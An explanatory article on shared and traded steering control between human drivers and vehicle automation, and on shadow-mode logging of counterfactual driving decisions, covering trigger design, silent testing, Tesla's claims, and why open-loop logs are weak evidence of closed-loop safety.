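# A human driver and a machine in control of one car: recording what the machine would have done, and the difficulties of shared steering

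## What does it mean for a person and a machine to drive the same car?

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for part of a journey while a person sits at the wheel. The machine that does this is the *automation*, whether it only assists the driver or drives unaided. It can relate to the person in quite different ways, as one ordinary situation shows. A car is travelling down a town street at 50 km/h. A delivery van has stopped in its lane 60 metres ahead, a little over four seconds away. The person sees room to pull out and pass. The automation, using the car's cameras, computes that the car should stay in its lane and brake.

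Suppose the automation's software processes the live camera images, but its output doesn't reach the steering or the pedals. When the person pulls out and passes the van, the software logs when and how hard it would have braked, without anyone in the car noticing. Engineers call this *shadow mode*, a term best known from Tesla. The logged braking is a *counterfactual decision*, meaning what the automation would have done had it been in control.

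In *shared control*, the person and the machine both act on the steering at the same time. For example, the person might turn the wheel towards the gap beside a van while an electric motor turns the same wheel back towards the middle of the lane. The person feels the motor's push, and the car's path depends on the sum of the two efforts. The car may go round the van or stay behind it. It may also take a path between the two and hit the van's rear corner, even though either plan alone was sensible.

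The person and the machine can also take turns driving, which is called *traded control*. The automation drives while the person waits, and the car stops behind the van. If the person would rather pass, they take hold of the wheel, the automation switches off, and they drive alone.

### Sharing and trading

The distinction between shared and traded control goes back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. A human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) still uses Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 wording.

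Later writers narrowed the idea of sharing. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition under which the human and the machine must both perceive and act, must work continuously on the same specific task, and must each be able to do it alone when conditions are good. This excludes lane-departure warnings, because they only advise, and anti-lock brakes, because a driver can't do with the pedal what they do. It also excludes a car in which the person steers and the machine controls speed, because each is doing a separate task.

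Researchers use these terms more loosely. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) even gives the 1978 definitions the wrong way round in its introduction.

The distinction applies to each control separately. De Winter and colleagues describe a driver who feels guiding torques at the steering wheel while adaptive cruise control keeps the distance to the car in front. This driver shares control of the steering with the machine but trades control of the speed. Control can also be traded without the driver's consent, as when automatic emergency braking takes over the brakes because a crash is imminent (0.8 seconds away, in one of their examples).

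A test-track experiment that Petermeijer and others published in 2022 resembles the scene with the van. The automation steered a car uncomfortably close to a parked car, using the same algorithm under traded and shared control. Under traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Under shared control, they could nudge the car outwards with the automation still running, but they felt the wheel push back. De Winter and colleagues expect both experiences to annoy people. The drivers in this experiment preferred shared control, but a single manoeuvre on a closed track is weak evidence of what they would prefer on a commute.

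Researchers often explain shared control by comparison. In one comparison, a flying instructor and a student sit at linked controls, and the instructor can either move the stick or hold it stiffly so that the student feels resistance to a bad input. In another, a rider gives a horse a loose or tight rein. De Winter objects that the horse comparison doesn't explain how to build anything and that riding is notably dangerous.

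### How a motor joins the driver at the steering wheel

In most cars, a mechanical column still connects the steering wheel to the rack, the bar that slides sideways to turn the front wheels. Power steering adds a motor to this linkage. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (Costley, Kunz and colleagues, 2017) describes the power steering in a 2013 Ford Focus Electric. At the base of the column is a torsion bar, a rod that twists slightly under load. A sensor measures the twist to determine how hard the driver is turning, and a control unit uses this measurement to set how much the motor helps. The motor helps less at high speed for the same driver effort.

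The twist is tiny. In the steering systems that Chugh, Bruzelius and Kulcsár (2024), in *Robust H∞ Position Controller for Steering Systems*, measured, the bar had a stiffness of about 143 newton-metres per radian, so one newton-metre of torque twists it by 0.4 degrees. (On a steering wheel of 19 cm radius, one newton-metre is roughly the effect of hanging half a kilogram from the rim.)

The motor in this hardware doesn't have to follow the driver. Costley's team at Utah State University noticed that their Focus had the same steering motor as the self-parking version, and inferred that the motor was strong enough to turn the wheels on its own. They inserted their own controller between the torque sensor and the control unit and sent a fake signal that imitated a driver turning the wheel. With similar changes at the pedals, the car followed a preset path.

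When a driver and a motor both turn the wheel, their torques simply add. The equation of motion in *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) is

$$J_s\ddot{\varphi} + B_s\dot{\varphi} = T_d + T_h + T_a$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle of the steering wheel, $J_s$ is the inertia of the steering system (how much it resists being sped up) and $B_s$ is its damping (how much it resists moving). The terms on the right are the driver's torque $T_d$, the automation's guidance torque $T_h$, and the aligning torque $T_a$, with which the tyres pull the wheel back towards straight ahead. If the driver applies 4 newton-metres to the left and the motor applies 4 to the right, the two cancel and only the tyres move the wheel, so it feels to the driver as if the wheel won't turn.

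Which of them prevails therefore depends largely on how strong the designer lets the motor be. In the experimental rig of *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020), the motor and its gearing could deliver 70 newton-metres at the steering wheel, equivalent to nearly 40 kg hanging from the rim. The researchers capped the guidance at 5 newton-metres, equivalent to under 3 kg, so that a driver could always *override* it, or defeat its command, by pushing harder. The cap is set in software and largely determines each party's *authority*, its share of influence over how the car moves.

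A driver holding the wheel adds the inertia of their arms to the steering. Chugh and colleagues point out that the amount varies with the person and the firmness of the grip. As that inertia grows, a conventional controller that holds the wheel to a target angle responds less well to fast changes. The designer has to tune the motor without knowing exactly how much inertia it will have to move.

*Steer-by-wire* removes the steering column. One motor creates an artificial feel at the steering wheel, another moves the rack, and only electronic signals pass between them. In normal driving the angle of the steering wheel sets the target for the rack, but software can also turn the road wheels without turning the steering wheel, or blend the driver's command with the automation's before either reaches the road wheels (*input mixing*). In a car with a column, the driver and the automation both apply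 force to the steering wheel and each can sense the other's force (*haptic shared control*). Marcano and colleagues observe that a driver who applies enough force can override the automation in such a car. Without a column, the designer can give the automation final control.

Steer-by-wire can help when a car brakes with one side on ice and the other on dry road, which tends to make it swing round. Dominic Neumann of the supplier Bosch told the trade site Automotive IQ, in an interview for *What Is Steer-by-Wire?*, that the system can counter-steer at once and "remove the driver from the loop". With no steel shaft as a backup, the electronics must keep steering after a failure. Infiniti sold the first series-production car of this kind, the Q50, in 2013, and within months recalled some over a fault that could disable the system in freezing weather.

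Steer-by-wire is still uncommon. Mercedes-Benz announced it in April 2025 for production cars from 2026 (WardsAuto, 2025), and *What is steer-by-wire and is it safe?* (Askew, 2026) lists Tesla, Lexus and Nio among the other makers. An older text of UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment (EUR-Lex), already permitted steering with no mechanical connection, and it described assistance as help for a driver who "remains in primary control". China's new standard, in force since 1 July 2026, allows cars with no mechanical backup, according to Automotive IQ.

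### Who must watch the road, and who is responsible

The usual scale of automation comes from the engineering body SAE International. Its levels describe only which parts of the driving belong to the person and which to the machine while a given feature is running. The table condenses SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who must act when the automation reaches its limits |
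|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | Does not apply |
| 1 | The automation does one, the person the other | The person | The person, at once |
| 2 | The automation does both | The person | The person, at once |
| 3 | The automation, within stated conditions | The automation | The person, after a request |
| 4 | The automation, within stated conditions | The automation | The automation |
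| 5 | The automation, wherever a typical driver could manage | The automation | The automation |

The most important distinction is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car has *driver assistance*. It may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the person must supervise it the whole time. From level 3 upwards, the car has an *automated driving system* and the person may look away, although at level 3 they must stay ready to respond when the car prompts them or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a broken suspension part.

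The feature's design and the instructions to the user determine these roles, regardless of how the user behaves. SAE International says explicitly that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but is neglecting the role. Emergency braking and lane-keeping corrections fall outside the scale because they act only for a moment.

The level also depends on which feature is running at the time. In shadow mode the software only writes to a log, so if no other feature is on, the person is driving at level 0, even if the software is good enough for level 4. The levels don't specify whether control is shared or traded. The same level 2 lane-centring software could stay on and push gently against a driver's correction, or switch off at the first touch.

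Legal responsibility is a separate matter, which SAE International leaves to legislators. In ordinary driving and with driver assistance, the law generally holds the driver responsible. In his debate with de Winter, Abbink objects that this makes a scapegoat of a driver whom the design has encouraged to stop paying attention.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the higher levels of automation. According to the legal site Mondaq, the person in the driver's seat is not liable for how an authorised car drives while its self-driving feature is on. Responsibility moves to a designated company, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. The person's protection ends once the car has issued a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and the time allowed has run out. Whoever was at fault, an insurer compensates the victims first and can then pursue the party responsible.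 Many provisions of the Act were not yet in force in early 2026.

### Open loop and closed loop

Someone in a shower turns the tap, feels the water, and turns the tap again. This is a *closed loop*, because each turn changes the water that prompts the next turn. A second person stands outside the cubicle with a thermometer, writing down "I'd make it hotter" or "I'd leave it there". However good these notes are, they don't change the water. The second person is working in *open loop*, which means their decisions have no effect on what they see next.

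Delayed feedback can make a closed loop hard to control. Hot water takes a few seconds to travel along the pipe, so an impatient bather turns the tap too far, gets scalded, then corrects too far and freezes. Two bathers who each control a tap and react to the same delayed water can do worse than either would alone.

Automation in shadow mode records what it would have done while a human drives. Suppose its steering errs by one degree to the left. If it were controlling the car at 50 km/h, the car would drift about a quarter of a metre sideways every second and soon be near the kerb or the oncoming lane. In shadow mode, the human driver keeps the car in the middle, so the log contains one-degree disagreements that look trivial. It contains no view of the road from near the kerb or the oncoming lane, and no record of what the automation would have done there.

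In traded control, the person and the machine take turns driving, whereas in shared control they drive at the same time, each reacting to a car that the other is also moving.

### Two claims

People often claim that a log recorded in shadow mode can be used to determine safely whether a machine is fit to drive. The recording is safe because the automation has no control over the steering. Judging fitness from the log is harder, because the machine's decisions are recorded in open loop, where they don't affect the car, while driving is closed loop, where each decision changes what the driver faces next. The claim therefore depends on whether disagreements with a human driver predict how the automation would perform in control. In the opening scene, the log would contain "brake" where the person chose "pass". Both choices were safe, but a simple count of disagreements would treat that entry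 as an error.

People often warn that letting a person and a machine steer at once is unstable and dangerous unless it is clear who is in command. This warning combines several separate ideas. To a control engineer, *unstable* means that a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. A driver and a motor can push steadily against each other without instability, and the wheel just feels heavy. *Dangerous* is a claim about crashes. Being *in command* might mean applying the stronger torque or having legal responsibility, and a careless design could give these to different parties.

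Specialists disagree about whether drivers should share control with the automation or trade it back and forth. In de Winter and colleagues' debate, Abbink argues that drivers should share control as long as they bear the responsibility, because they can then feel the automation's mistakes through their hands and correct them immediately. De Winter replies that keeping a person involved also keeps human error, and that sharing control adds opposing torques on the wheel. Petermeijer would trade control where driving is simple and the car can give long notice of a handover, and share it where the automation's limits are hard to foresee. All three acknowledge that the arguments rest mainly on simulator studies, and they label their chart of which arrangement suits which surroundings as hypothetical.

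## How can a machine record what it would have done while a person drives?

Serious crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that an automated car has fewer of them than human drivers do. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* (2026) estimates that traditional testing would take decades, or hundreds of millions of miles. A large carmaker's customers cover that distance quickly, but they mostly drive the cars themselves. Shadow mode makes use of the journeys in which a person is driving.

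### From the camera to the engineer

The software follows the same steps as when it drives. Cameras and other sensors measure the surroundings many times a second. A perception program turns the measurements into a list of objects, such as a van 60 metres ahead, and a prediction program estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller works out the steering, braking and acceleration needed to follow them. In shadow mode, the car does not carry out these commands.

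*EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with four modes. In the mode for measurement drives, a person drives while the sensors and computers stay on, but the electronics disconnect them from the steering, brakes and accelerator. The researchers can then run their driving software in what they call "ghost mode". In another mode, the software drives the car on public roads, with a safety driver who can override it.

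While the silent software plans, the car also records what the driver does with the wheel and pedals, and another program compares the plans with the driver's actions. On an ordinary road, the two match closely most of the time. Storing all the matching data would cost a lot and engineers would learn little from it, so they write *triggers*, rules that pick out the moments worth keeping.

The interesting part may already be over by the time a trigger fires, so the car keeps the most recent data in a *ring buffer*, a fixed-size memory in which new data overwrites the oldest. When the trigger fires, the car saves the buffer's contents and the next few seconds of data. If a car has eight cameras that each produce 5 megabits of compressed video per second, an hour of driving fills 18 gigabytes, but a fifteen-second clip takes only 75 megabytes, which a car can reasonably upload.

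*An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes what happens after the upload as a "data closed loop". The developer searches the collected clips for instructive cases, labels them with the help of software, retrains the driving programs and tests the result in simulation. The name is slightly misleading, because this loop runs through the developer and ends in a later version of the software, while the silent software still works in open loop during the journey.

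The upload also brings in the law. Daniel Pauly, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, pointed out in 2019 that anything linked to a vehicle's identification number counts as personal data in Europe, so a carmaker may collect it only within the limits of the General Data Protection Regulation. A carmaker also can't collect evidence of a danger and then leave it unread, since it has to process safety-relevant data once it has them. Pauly found no regulatory or technical standard for shadow mode at that time. (The recorders that some laws now require in cars serve a different purpose, namely to establish who was driving.)

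### One entry in the log

The table shows an invented entry for the scene with the delivery van. Real formats differ from one company to another.

| Field | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 14:32:07, town street | Lets engineers look up the map, the light and the weather |
| Software version | 8.2, silent | The result applies to this version only |
| In control | Driver, no assistance on | Shows whether the comparison is with a person or with another automation |
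| Speed | 50 km/h | Needed to judge both actions |
| Objects perceived | Van, stationary, 60 m ahead, 97% confidence; oncoming lane clear | What the software took the scene to be |
| Driver's action | Steering wheel 20° left, no braking | What happened |
| Planned action | Steering wheel straight, braking at 1.8 m/s² | The counterfactual decision |
| Trigger | Braking differs by more than 1.5 m/s² for half a second | Why the car kept this moment |
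| Clip | From 10 s before to 5 s after | The raw material for review |
| Review | Both actions acceptable | A judgement that someone adds later |

The planned braking is sound, since it would stop the car about six metres behind the van. The trigger fired only because the driver did something else. The field for perceived objects matters most when the plan looks foolish, because it shows whether the planner chose badly or chose sensibly based on a mistaken perception of the street. The entry has no field for what would have happened if the car had braked, because the plan was never carried out.

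### What counts as a disagreement?

The simplest trigger saves the moment when the software's planned steering angle, speed or braking differs from the driver's by more than a set amount. If engineers set that amount low, the car records many harmless differences in style, and if they set it high, it misses slow errors, such as a gentle drift towards the kerb. Small differences in timing can also set off the trigger. If the driver and the software brake for the same red light half a second apart, their braking differs sharply for that half second, even though their driving is nearly the same. The trigger in the invented entry would ignore a difference that lasted less than half a second.

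Using a threshold also means judging the software against the driver. Su Qingtao, who interviewed Chinese engineers about shadow mode for the site 42HOW, objects that drivers make mistakes and that two good drivers may handle the same scene differently. One engineer he cites, Wang Haowei, takes a large gap as a sign that the driver has erred, perhaps by stamping on the accelerator instead of the brake, and would have the car warn them. Wang takes a small gap as a sign that the software needs refining and should learn from the driver. This rule seems too crude, because the gap at the van is large although nobody has erred, and software that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle would also produce a large gap.

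Emergency braking is easier to compare because the software either would have braked hard or it wouldn't. If it would have braked but the driver carried on without trouble, engineers count a *false positive*, or needless brake. If the driver crashed or had to brake hard while the software planned no braking, they count a *false negative*, or missed brake. Someone still has to review the clips, because if a driver swerved around a child without crashing, braking could be counted as needless even though it would have been justified.

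Large fleets are useful for finding such rare events. Suppose a new emergency brake would fire needlessly once every 10,000 km. Thirty test cars that each cover 300 km a day would produce about one case a day. A hundred thousand customers' cars that each cover 30 km a day would produce 300, and in shadow mode none of these cases would make a car brake.

A subtler method measures how improbable the driver's path is under the machine's own planner. People usually attribute this idea to Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, and trace it to a talk by Narayanan and Bagnell (2019), *The Promise and Challenge of ML in Self-Driving*. The talk's abstract mentions learning from expert demonstrations but not a trigger of this kind, so the attribution rests on second-hand accounts. According to these, Aurora applied the idea to recordings on its servers rather than live in customers'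 cars.

Aurora has described the kind of planner that the method needs. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the software proposes many possible paths, ranks them and follows the best, many times a second. It learns the ranking from expert human driving, by giving each path $\tau$ in a context $c$ a reward $R$ such that the paths people really took come out as most probable. In the maximum-entropy model, which Bagnell names as the foundation, rewards and probabilities are two forms of the same thing:

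$$P(\tau \mid c) = \frac{e^{R(\tau, c)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau', c)}}$$

Suppose the planner has four candidate paths at the van and gives a reward of 4 for braking in the lane, 2 for passing, 1 for creeping up close behind, and −3 for mounting the pavement. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11%, 4% and 0.08%. If the trigger fires below 1%, it records a driver who mounts the pavement but not one who passes the van, even though the braking threshold caught that manoeuvre. The measure therefore allows for several good responses to one scene, which the braking threshold can't do. However, a planner that has learned from people will rate their common bad habits as probable, so the measure won't flag them.

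Many triggers don't involve the driver. Su reports that Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described 221 triggers at a conference in 2021. One fires when the radar detects an object that the camera doesn't, and another fires when the vision software's outline of an object jitters too much. The 2023 survey also describes programs that learn only from normal driving and flag whatever looks different. Su found that Chinese carmakers mostly used the term "shadow mode" only for the comparison with the driver, which may explain why engineers disagree about how useful it is.

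### A virtual car that drives on

Comparing the machine's plan with the driver's action at one instant does not show how the plan would have continued. Wachenfeld and Winner proposed a fuller method, *virtual assessment of automation in field operation*, or VAAFO. Wang's doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (2021), developed it into a working system. While the person drives, a simulated car receives the real car's sensor data and carries out the machine's decisions in a virtual copy of the street.

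The two cars soon separate, and then the real car's measurements no longer fit the virtual one. Suppose the real car has pulled out two metres to the left, while the virtual car has braked in its lane and is five metres behind. The real sensors detect a cyclist 20 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. For the virtual car, the cyclist is 25 metres ahead but only 1 metre to the right, and much more of a concern. Wang's system converts coordinates this way. It also has settings for a virtual car's "lifetime" and "birth cycle", roughly how long each one runs and how often a new one starts. A long lifetime reveals more of the plan, but the virtual car may end up where the real sensors have a poor view, among traffic that is reacting to the real car.

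Wang, Storms and Winner (2022), in *Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing*, base their triggers on an index of how critical the situation has become. This largely avoids treating the driver as the standard. If the virtual car stops calmly behind the van, it is in no danger, so the clip need not be kept, whatever the real driver did. The researchers want to run the method in customers' cars, and they conclude that it can discover unsafe situations that nobody had thought of. They illustrate it with two simulated cases and one real one. These show that the method works in principle, but not how many dangerous faults it would catch or miss.

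The driver in this scheme needn't be human. An older version of the automation can drive while a newer version runs silently. Engineers can also test a single part of the software this way. *Runtime unknown unsafe scenarios identification for SOTIF of autonomous vehicles* reports field experiments that applied silent testing to a program that detects lane markings. (SOTIF, or safety of the intended functionality, concerns dangers that arise when nothing has broken.) Wang's project page, *Verification and validation*, also describes silent tests of whole driving systems in towns and on motorways.

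### What Tesla has claimed and what it has documented

In May 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that, according to Tesla, cars with its self-driving hardware had driven roughly 780 million miles since October 2014. This mileage does not show how often the software would have agreed with the drivers.

That October Tesla announced new hardware and said that Autopilot, its driver assistance, would run on it in shadow mode. According to *Tesla's new Autopilot will run in 'shadow mode'*, the company wanted to count false positives and false negatives, check whether the software would have avoided crashes that happened, and look for crashes it would have caused. Elon Musk, the chief executive, was proposing to prove safety largely from decisions that no car had carried out. He expected the data to show "a material improvement in the accident rate over manually driven cars" and thought regulators would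 then be comfortable approving the system.

Tesla gave a more formal description in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles about the year to December 2017, which Automotive Testing Technology International quoted at length. Tesla wrote that features run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, and that it compares them with Autopilot and with how people drive. It also reported that it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. The letter mentions "billions of miles" of driving data, but the software may not have compared its decisions with the driver's on all of those miles. The quoted text contains no count of disagreements or accident rate derived from them.

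By April 2019, Tesla said it had a fleet of 425,000 cars and could shadow-test many millions of miles a day, according to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*. Axios added that it was unclear whether this data trained a system better than other companies' more deliberate testing. Several experts told Axios that an independent party should assess each company's safety claims.

Carmakers seem to have published little about silent logging in 2025 and 2026. The most detailed recent document is Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's level 2 system. Its overview lists eight studies, which, from their descriptions, are based on driving that took place. For example, Tesla reports nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system on in 2025, and major collision rates 40 to 69% lower, depending on road type, than in Teslas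 driven manually with active safety features. Tesla concedes that these fleet comparisons don't control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may switch the system on where driving is easier.

Musk's public milestone has changed in the same way. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the fleet has passed the distance he said in January was necessary for safe unsupervised driving. The system steered for those miles while a person supervised. Tesla may well still use shadow mode to find training examples and try out new features, but its public evidence for safety now comes mainly from cars that its software was driving.

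### "Shadow driving" can mean the reverse

Some engineers use almost the same name for that supervised arrangement. DeKort (2019), in *End Public ‘Shadow’ Driving!*, defines public shadow driving as testing in which a person in the driver's seat lets go of the wheel and gives control to the system under test. "Shadow" here refers to the person. DeKort objects that this relies on the person reacting fast enough to prevent a crash, and would do most of the testing in simulation. His objection doesn't apply to shadow mode, because the person is already driving.

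Waymo's arrival in Detroit is an example of supervised testing. The company spent months there with human monitors aboard before it began tests with nobody at the wheel, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). Such testing also produces disagreements, since the monitor can take over. But when a monitor grabs the wheel, the car is already where the automation has put it, perhaps too close to the kerb, and a shadow-mode log contains no such moments. Anyone reading a figure for "shadow miles" therefore needs to know whether a person or the machine was steering.

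### How far the method reaches in practice

Su concluded from his interviews that shadow mode may have been "mythologized". One reason was that the software needs a computer with spare capacity, and at the time most Chinese cars with level 2 assistance used a Mobileye chip that carmakers couldn't use for their own shadow software. They would have had to add a second chip to each car, and he expected them to do so in only a few. More open and powerful chips remove much of this obstacle, though shadow software still has to leave enough computing time for the car's active functions.

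It is harder to find out which part of the software was at fault. Suppose the log contains an unexpected emergency brake. If the perception program reported an obstacle that wasn't there, perception was at fault. If it correctly saw a car in the next lane but the prediction program wrongly expected that car to cut in, prediction was at fault. The planner may have done nothing wrong in either case, yet a simple comparison with the driver would still count the brake as a bad decision. Engineers have to trace such cases back by hand. Su says the company pays to transmit and store the data, and much of it then turns out to be useless for improving decisions.

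Recording triggered by disagreement between the driver and the software misses some faults. For example, the camera software may lose sight of a van for a few frames while a tracking program fills the gap. The planned path doesn't change and still matches the driver's, so nothing is recorded. Su mentions companies that look for sudden jumps between what the camera software detects and what the tracker reports, but he calls this laborious. The silent tests of lane-marking detection address the same problem by examining perception directly.

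The data may also be of limited use for training a vehicle designed for level 4, because customers' level 2 cars usually carry fewer or simpler sensors. Carmakers can fit better sensors in advance, but they can't be sure that the same sensors will still be in use years later. To get much value out of a clip, a developer has to rebuild the scene in a simulator and let the software drive in it. According to Su, few companies could do this with real recorded roads, and some that had advertised shadow mode later said that their data had "not been activated".

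Li, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving*, doubt that more recording would be enough even with good tools. They credit Tesla's huge collection of data with keeping the company ahead, but argue that each addition to such a collection is less likely than the last to contain a new kind of rare case. They also argue that a system trained only on recordings learns about driving only as a bystander would. As for using the recordings as evidence of safety, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that there is currently no basis for a technical assessment of what each of the many testing approaches can contribute.

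## How much can a record of untaken decisions prove?

To use a shadow-mode log as evidence, one has to work out what would have happened if the car had carried out the software's decisions. The recording helps with this only until the software and the driver first disagree. After that, the car under the software's control would have been somewhere else with a different view, like the virtual car in Wang's silent tests, and people nearby would have been reacting to different movements. The log keeps recording the driver's journey, which grows less and less like the one the software would have taken.

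Some disagreements survive this problem much better than others.

### Two disagreements

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. The brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². With speed $v$, reaction time $t_r$ and deceleration $a$, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The driver reacts after 1.5 seconds. The car covers 30 metres before the brakes come on and needs another 33.3 metres to stop, or 63.3 in all, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. According to the log, the software would have braked after 0.8 seconds. The car would then have needed 16 metres plus the same 33.3, or 49.3 in all, and would have stopped almost 11 metres short of the obstacle.

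Physics is almost enough to settle this case, because the obstacle stands still, the episode lasts about four seconds, and fairly large errors would not change the answer. The software could have waited 1.3 seconds before braking and still stopped in time. On a slippery road that limited deceleration to 4.6 m/s², braking after 0.8 seconds would still have been enough. The main unknown is whether another driver was following closely, in which case earlier braking might have replaced one crash with another.

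In the second case, a driver is doing 20 m/s in busy traffic, the software would have driven at 18, and the recording shows no incident. After ten seconds, though, the software's car would have been 20 metres further back, and somebody in the next lane might have merged into the longer gap. The software might then have eased off smoothly, or braked so hard that the car behind ran into it. It would also have reached the next traffic light about a second later, perhaps on red. Nobody can tell from the log whether driving 2 m/s slower would have been safer, because the log doesn't include the merge or the red light.

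*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes collision avoidance from conflict avoidance. *Collision avoidance* is urgent braking or swerving once a crash threatens. *Conflict avoidance* is the ordinary careful driving that stops the threat from arising, such as leaving a safe gap and not surprising other people. A log of untaken decisions can be good evidence about collision avoidance, but it is poor evidence about conflict avoidance, which unfolds over a longer time and depends on how other people respond.

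### The driver can be wrong

In the braking example, a score based on agreement with the driver would count against the software, although the driver crashed. Researchers in Delft and Groningen have instead used the software to judge the driver. Some insurers count how often a driver brakes hard, which penalises someone who brakes hard for a child as much as someone who wasn't paying attention. Driessen, Siebinga and colleagues (2024), in *How AI from Automated Driving Systems Can Contribute to the Assessment*, tried to tell these cases apart with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. Driessen drove three short scenes in a simulator, aiming for 50 km/h. In one he braked gently for two stationary buses, and in another he braked for them at the last moment. In the third, a bus pulled out from behind a high wall, forcing him to make an emergency stop. The researchers then fed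 the video and vehicle data to openpilot and recorded the speed it would have chosen.

When Driessen braked late for the visible buses, openpilot's chosen speed fell well below his actual speed before he touched the brake. When the hidden bus appeared, he and openpilot slowed at about the same time, because neither could have seen it sooner. The gap between the two speeds therefore distinguished avoidable hard braking from unavoidable hard braking, which a count of hard stops would not have done.

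This is a neat demonstration, but one of the researchers drove all three scenes and chose them to make the point. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and give no threshold for how much disagreement should count against a driver. They expect openpilot's mistakes to average out over months of driving. That seems reasonable for occasional mistakes, but not for a systematic one, such as always driving too cautiously at roundabouts. They also ask whether an expert driver or the software should have the final say about good driving, and suggest that several programs could act as a committee.

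The recording provides a good deal of evidence about Driessen's braking, because Driessen was driving, but little about how well openpilot would have stopped. The large gap in the late-braking scene grew as Driessen carried on towards the buses at full speed. If openpilot had been driving, it would have started to slow earlier, and the car would never have been so close to the buses at that speed.

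### Small errors in closed loop

Errors that look the same in a log can have very different effects on the road. The steady one-degree steering error described earlier would soon take a car out of its lane. If the error instead switched between one degree left and one degree right every half second, its average size in the log would be the same, but at 50 km/h the car would weave by only about 12 centimetres.

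The driver's corrections can hide a great deal. Suppose a program makes $T$ decisions on a journey and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one, as long as the car is where a competent driver would have put it. In shadow mode, the expected number of errors is $\varepsilon T$, because the driver restores a normal situation after every mistake. In control, the program has to cope with the results of its own error. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later decision is bad as well. When $\varepsilon T$ is small, the expected number of bad decisions is then about

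$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

A program that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute of driving. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the log would contain an average of 0.06 errors per minute, or one every 17 minutes. If the program were in control, it could make about 18 bad decisions per minute in the worst case, 300 times as many. A real program usually recovers, since a car that has drifted towards the kerb can steer back. But the log doesn't show how well the program recovers, so the same log is compatible with either excellent or terrible driving.

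Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a computer model of how people avoid crashes and then removed its mechanisms one at a time. One mechanism delays a new plan until enough evidence has built up that the old one is failing. Without it, the model responded much sooner in every scene. At a junction where another car turned into its path without stopping, this quicker version avoided every crash. When an oncoming car strayed partly into its lane, it braked to a halt at once, could no longer steer aside, and was usually hit. The original model crashed in only 6.3% of those runs. If engineers had recorded only the first response and scored it by how soon it came, they would have preferred the quicker version in both scenes.

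When the researchers removed a different mechanism, the model's uncertainty about what the other car would do next, the model swerved early towards the opposite lane and avoided the oncoming car every time. They warn that this was better only in hindsight. If the oncoming driver had turned back into their own lane, the same swerve could have caused a crash. A log has the same weakness because it contains only one continuation of each scene, and a reckless decision can look good if it happens to work out in that one.

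Schumann and colleagues also tested ADAPT, a machine-learned program that predicts how road users will move. They describe such programs as remarkably accurate at predicting routine driving, but ADAPT reproduced people's behaviour badly in the scene with the oncoming car. The researchers suspect that its training data contained too few critical moments and that its learning objectives were too simple. The test measured how well ADAPT imitated people, so it provides only indirect evidence about software that has to drive safely. But it suggests that a good average score on recorded traffic is a poor guide to performance in emergencies.

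### A biased sample

The way cars choose which clips to save adds a separate problem. Suppose a fleet passes through 10 million traffic scenes and saves the 1,000 in which the software and the driver disagreed. Reviewers watch the clips and find the software at fault in 200. That 20% failure rate applies only to scenes with a disagreement. The rate across all scenes could be higher than 200 in 10 million, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,999,000. If the driver and the software made the same mistake in one of every 100,000 of those, such as passing a school bus too fast, the software would have about 100 more faults that no one had counted.

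Engineers can reduce this bias by saving some clips at random. But to be 95% confident that the hidden mistake is rarer than one in 100,000, reviewers would have to watch about 300,000 random clips and find it in none of them. They would also need a standard other than the driver to recognise it.

Comparing two versions of the software by their number of disagreements is just as risky. A new version may disagree with drivers less often because it drives better or because it has learned their bad habits. If the engineers have changed the trigger between versions, the counts aren't comparable.

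### Letting the software drive in a simulator

Simulation is the usual way to continue past the point where the recording stops being valid. In a rebuilt scene, the software can drive its own car and respond to the results, but someone still has to decide what other road users do.

The simplest way to simulate the other road users is to replay their recorded movements exactly. This works for a few seconds, until the simulated car brakes where the real one didn't and the recorded car behind drives into it because its path is fixed. The alternative is to control the other road users with a program that reacts. Their behaviour is then plausible, but the result depends on how well the program imitates people. If the simulated drivers always brake in time, the software under test will look safer than it is.

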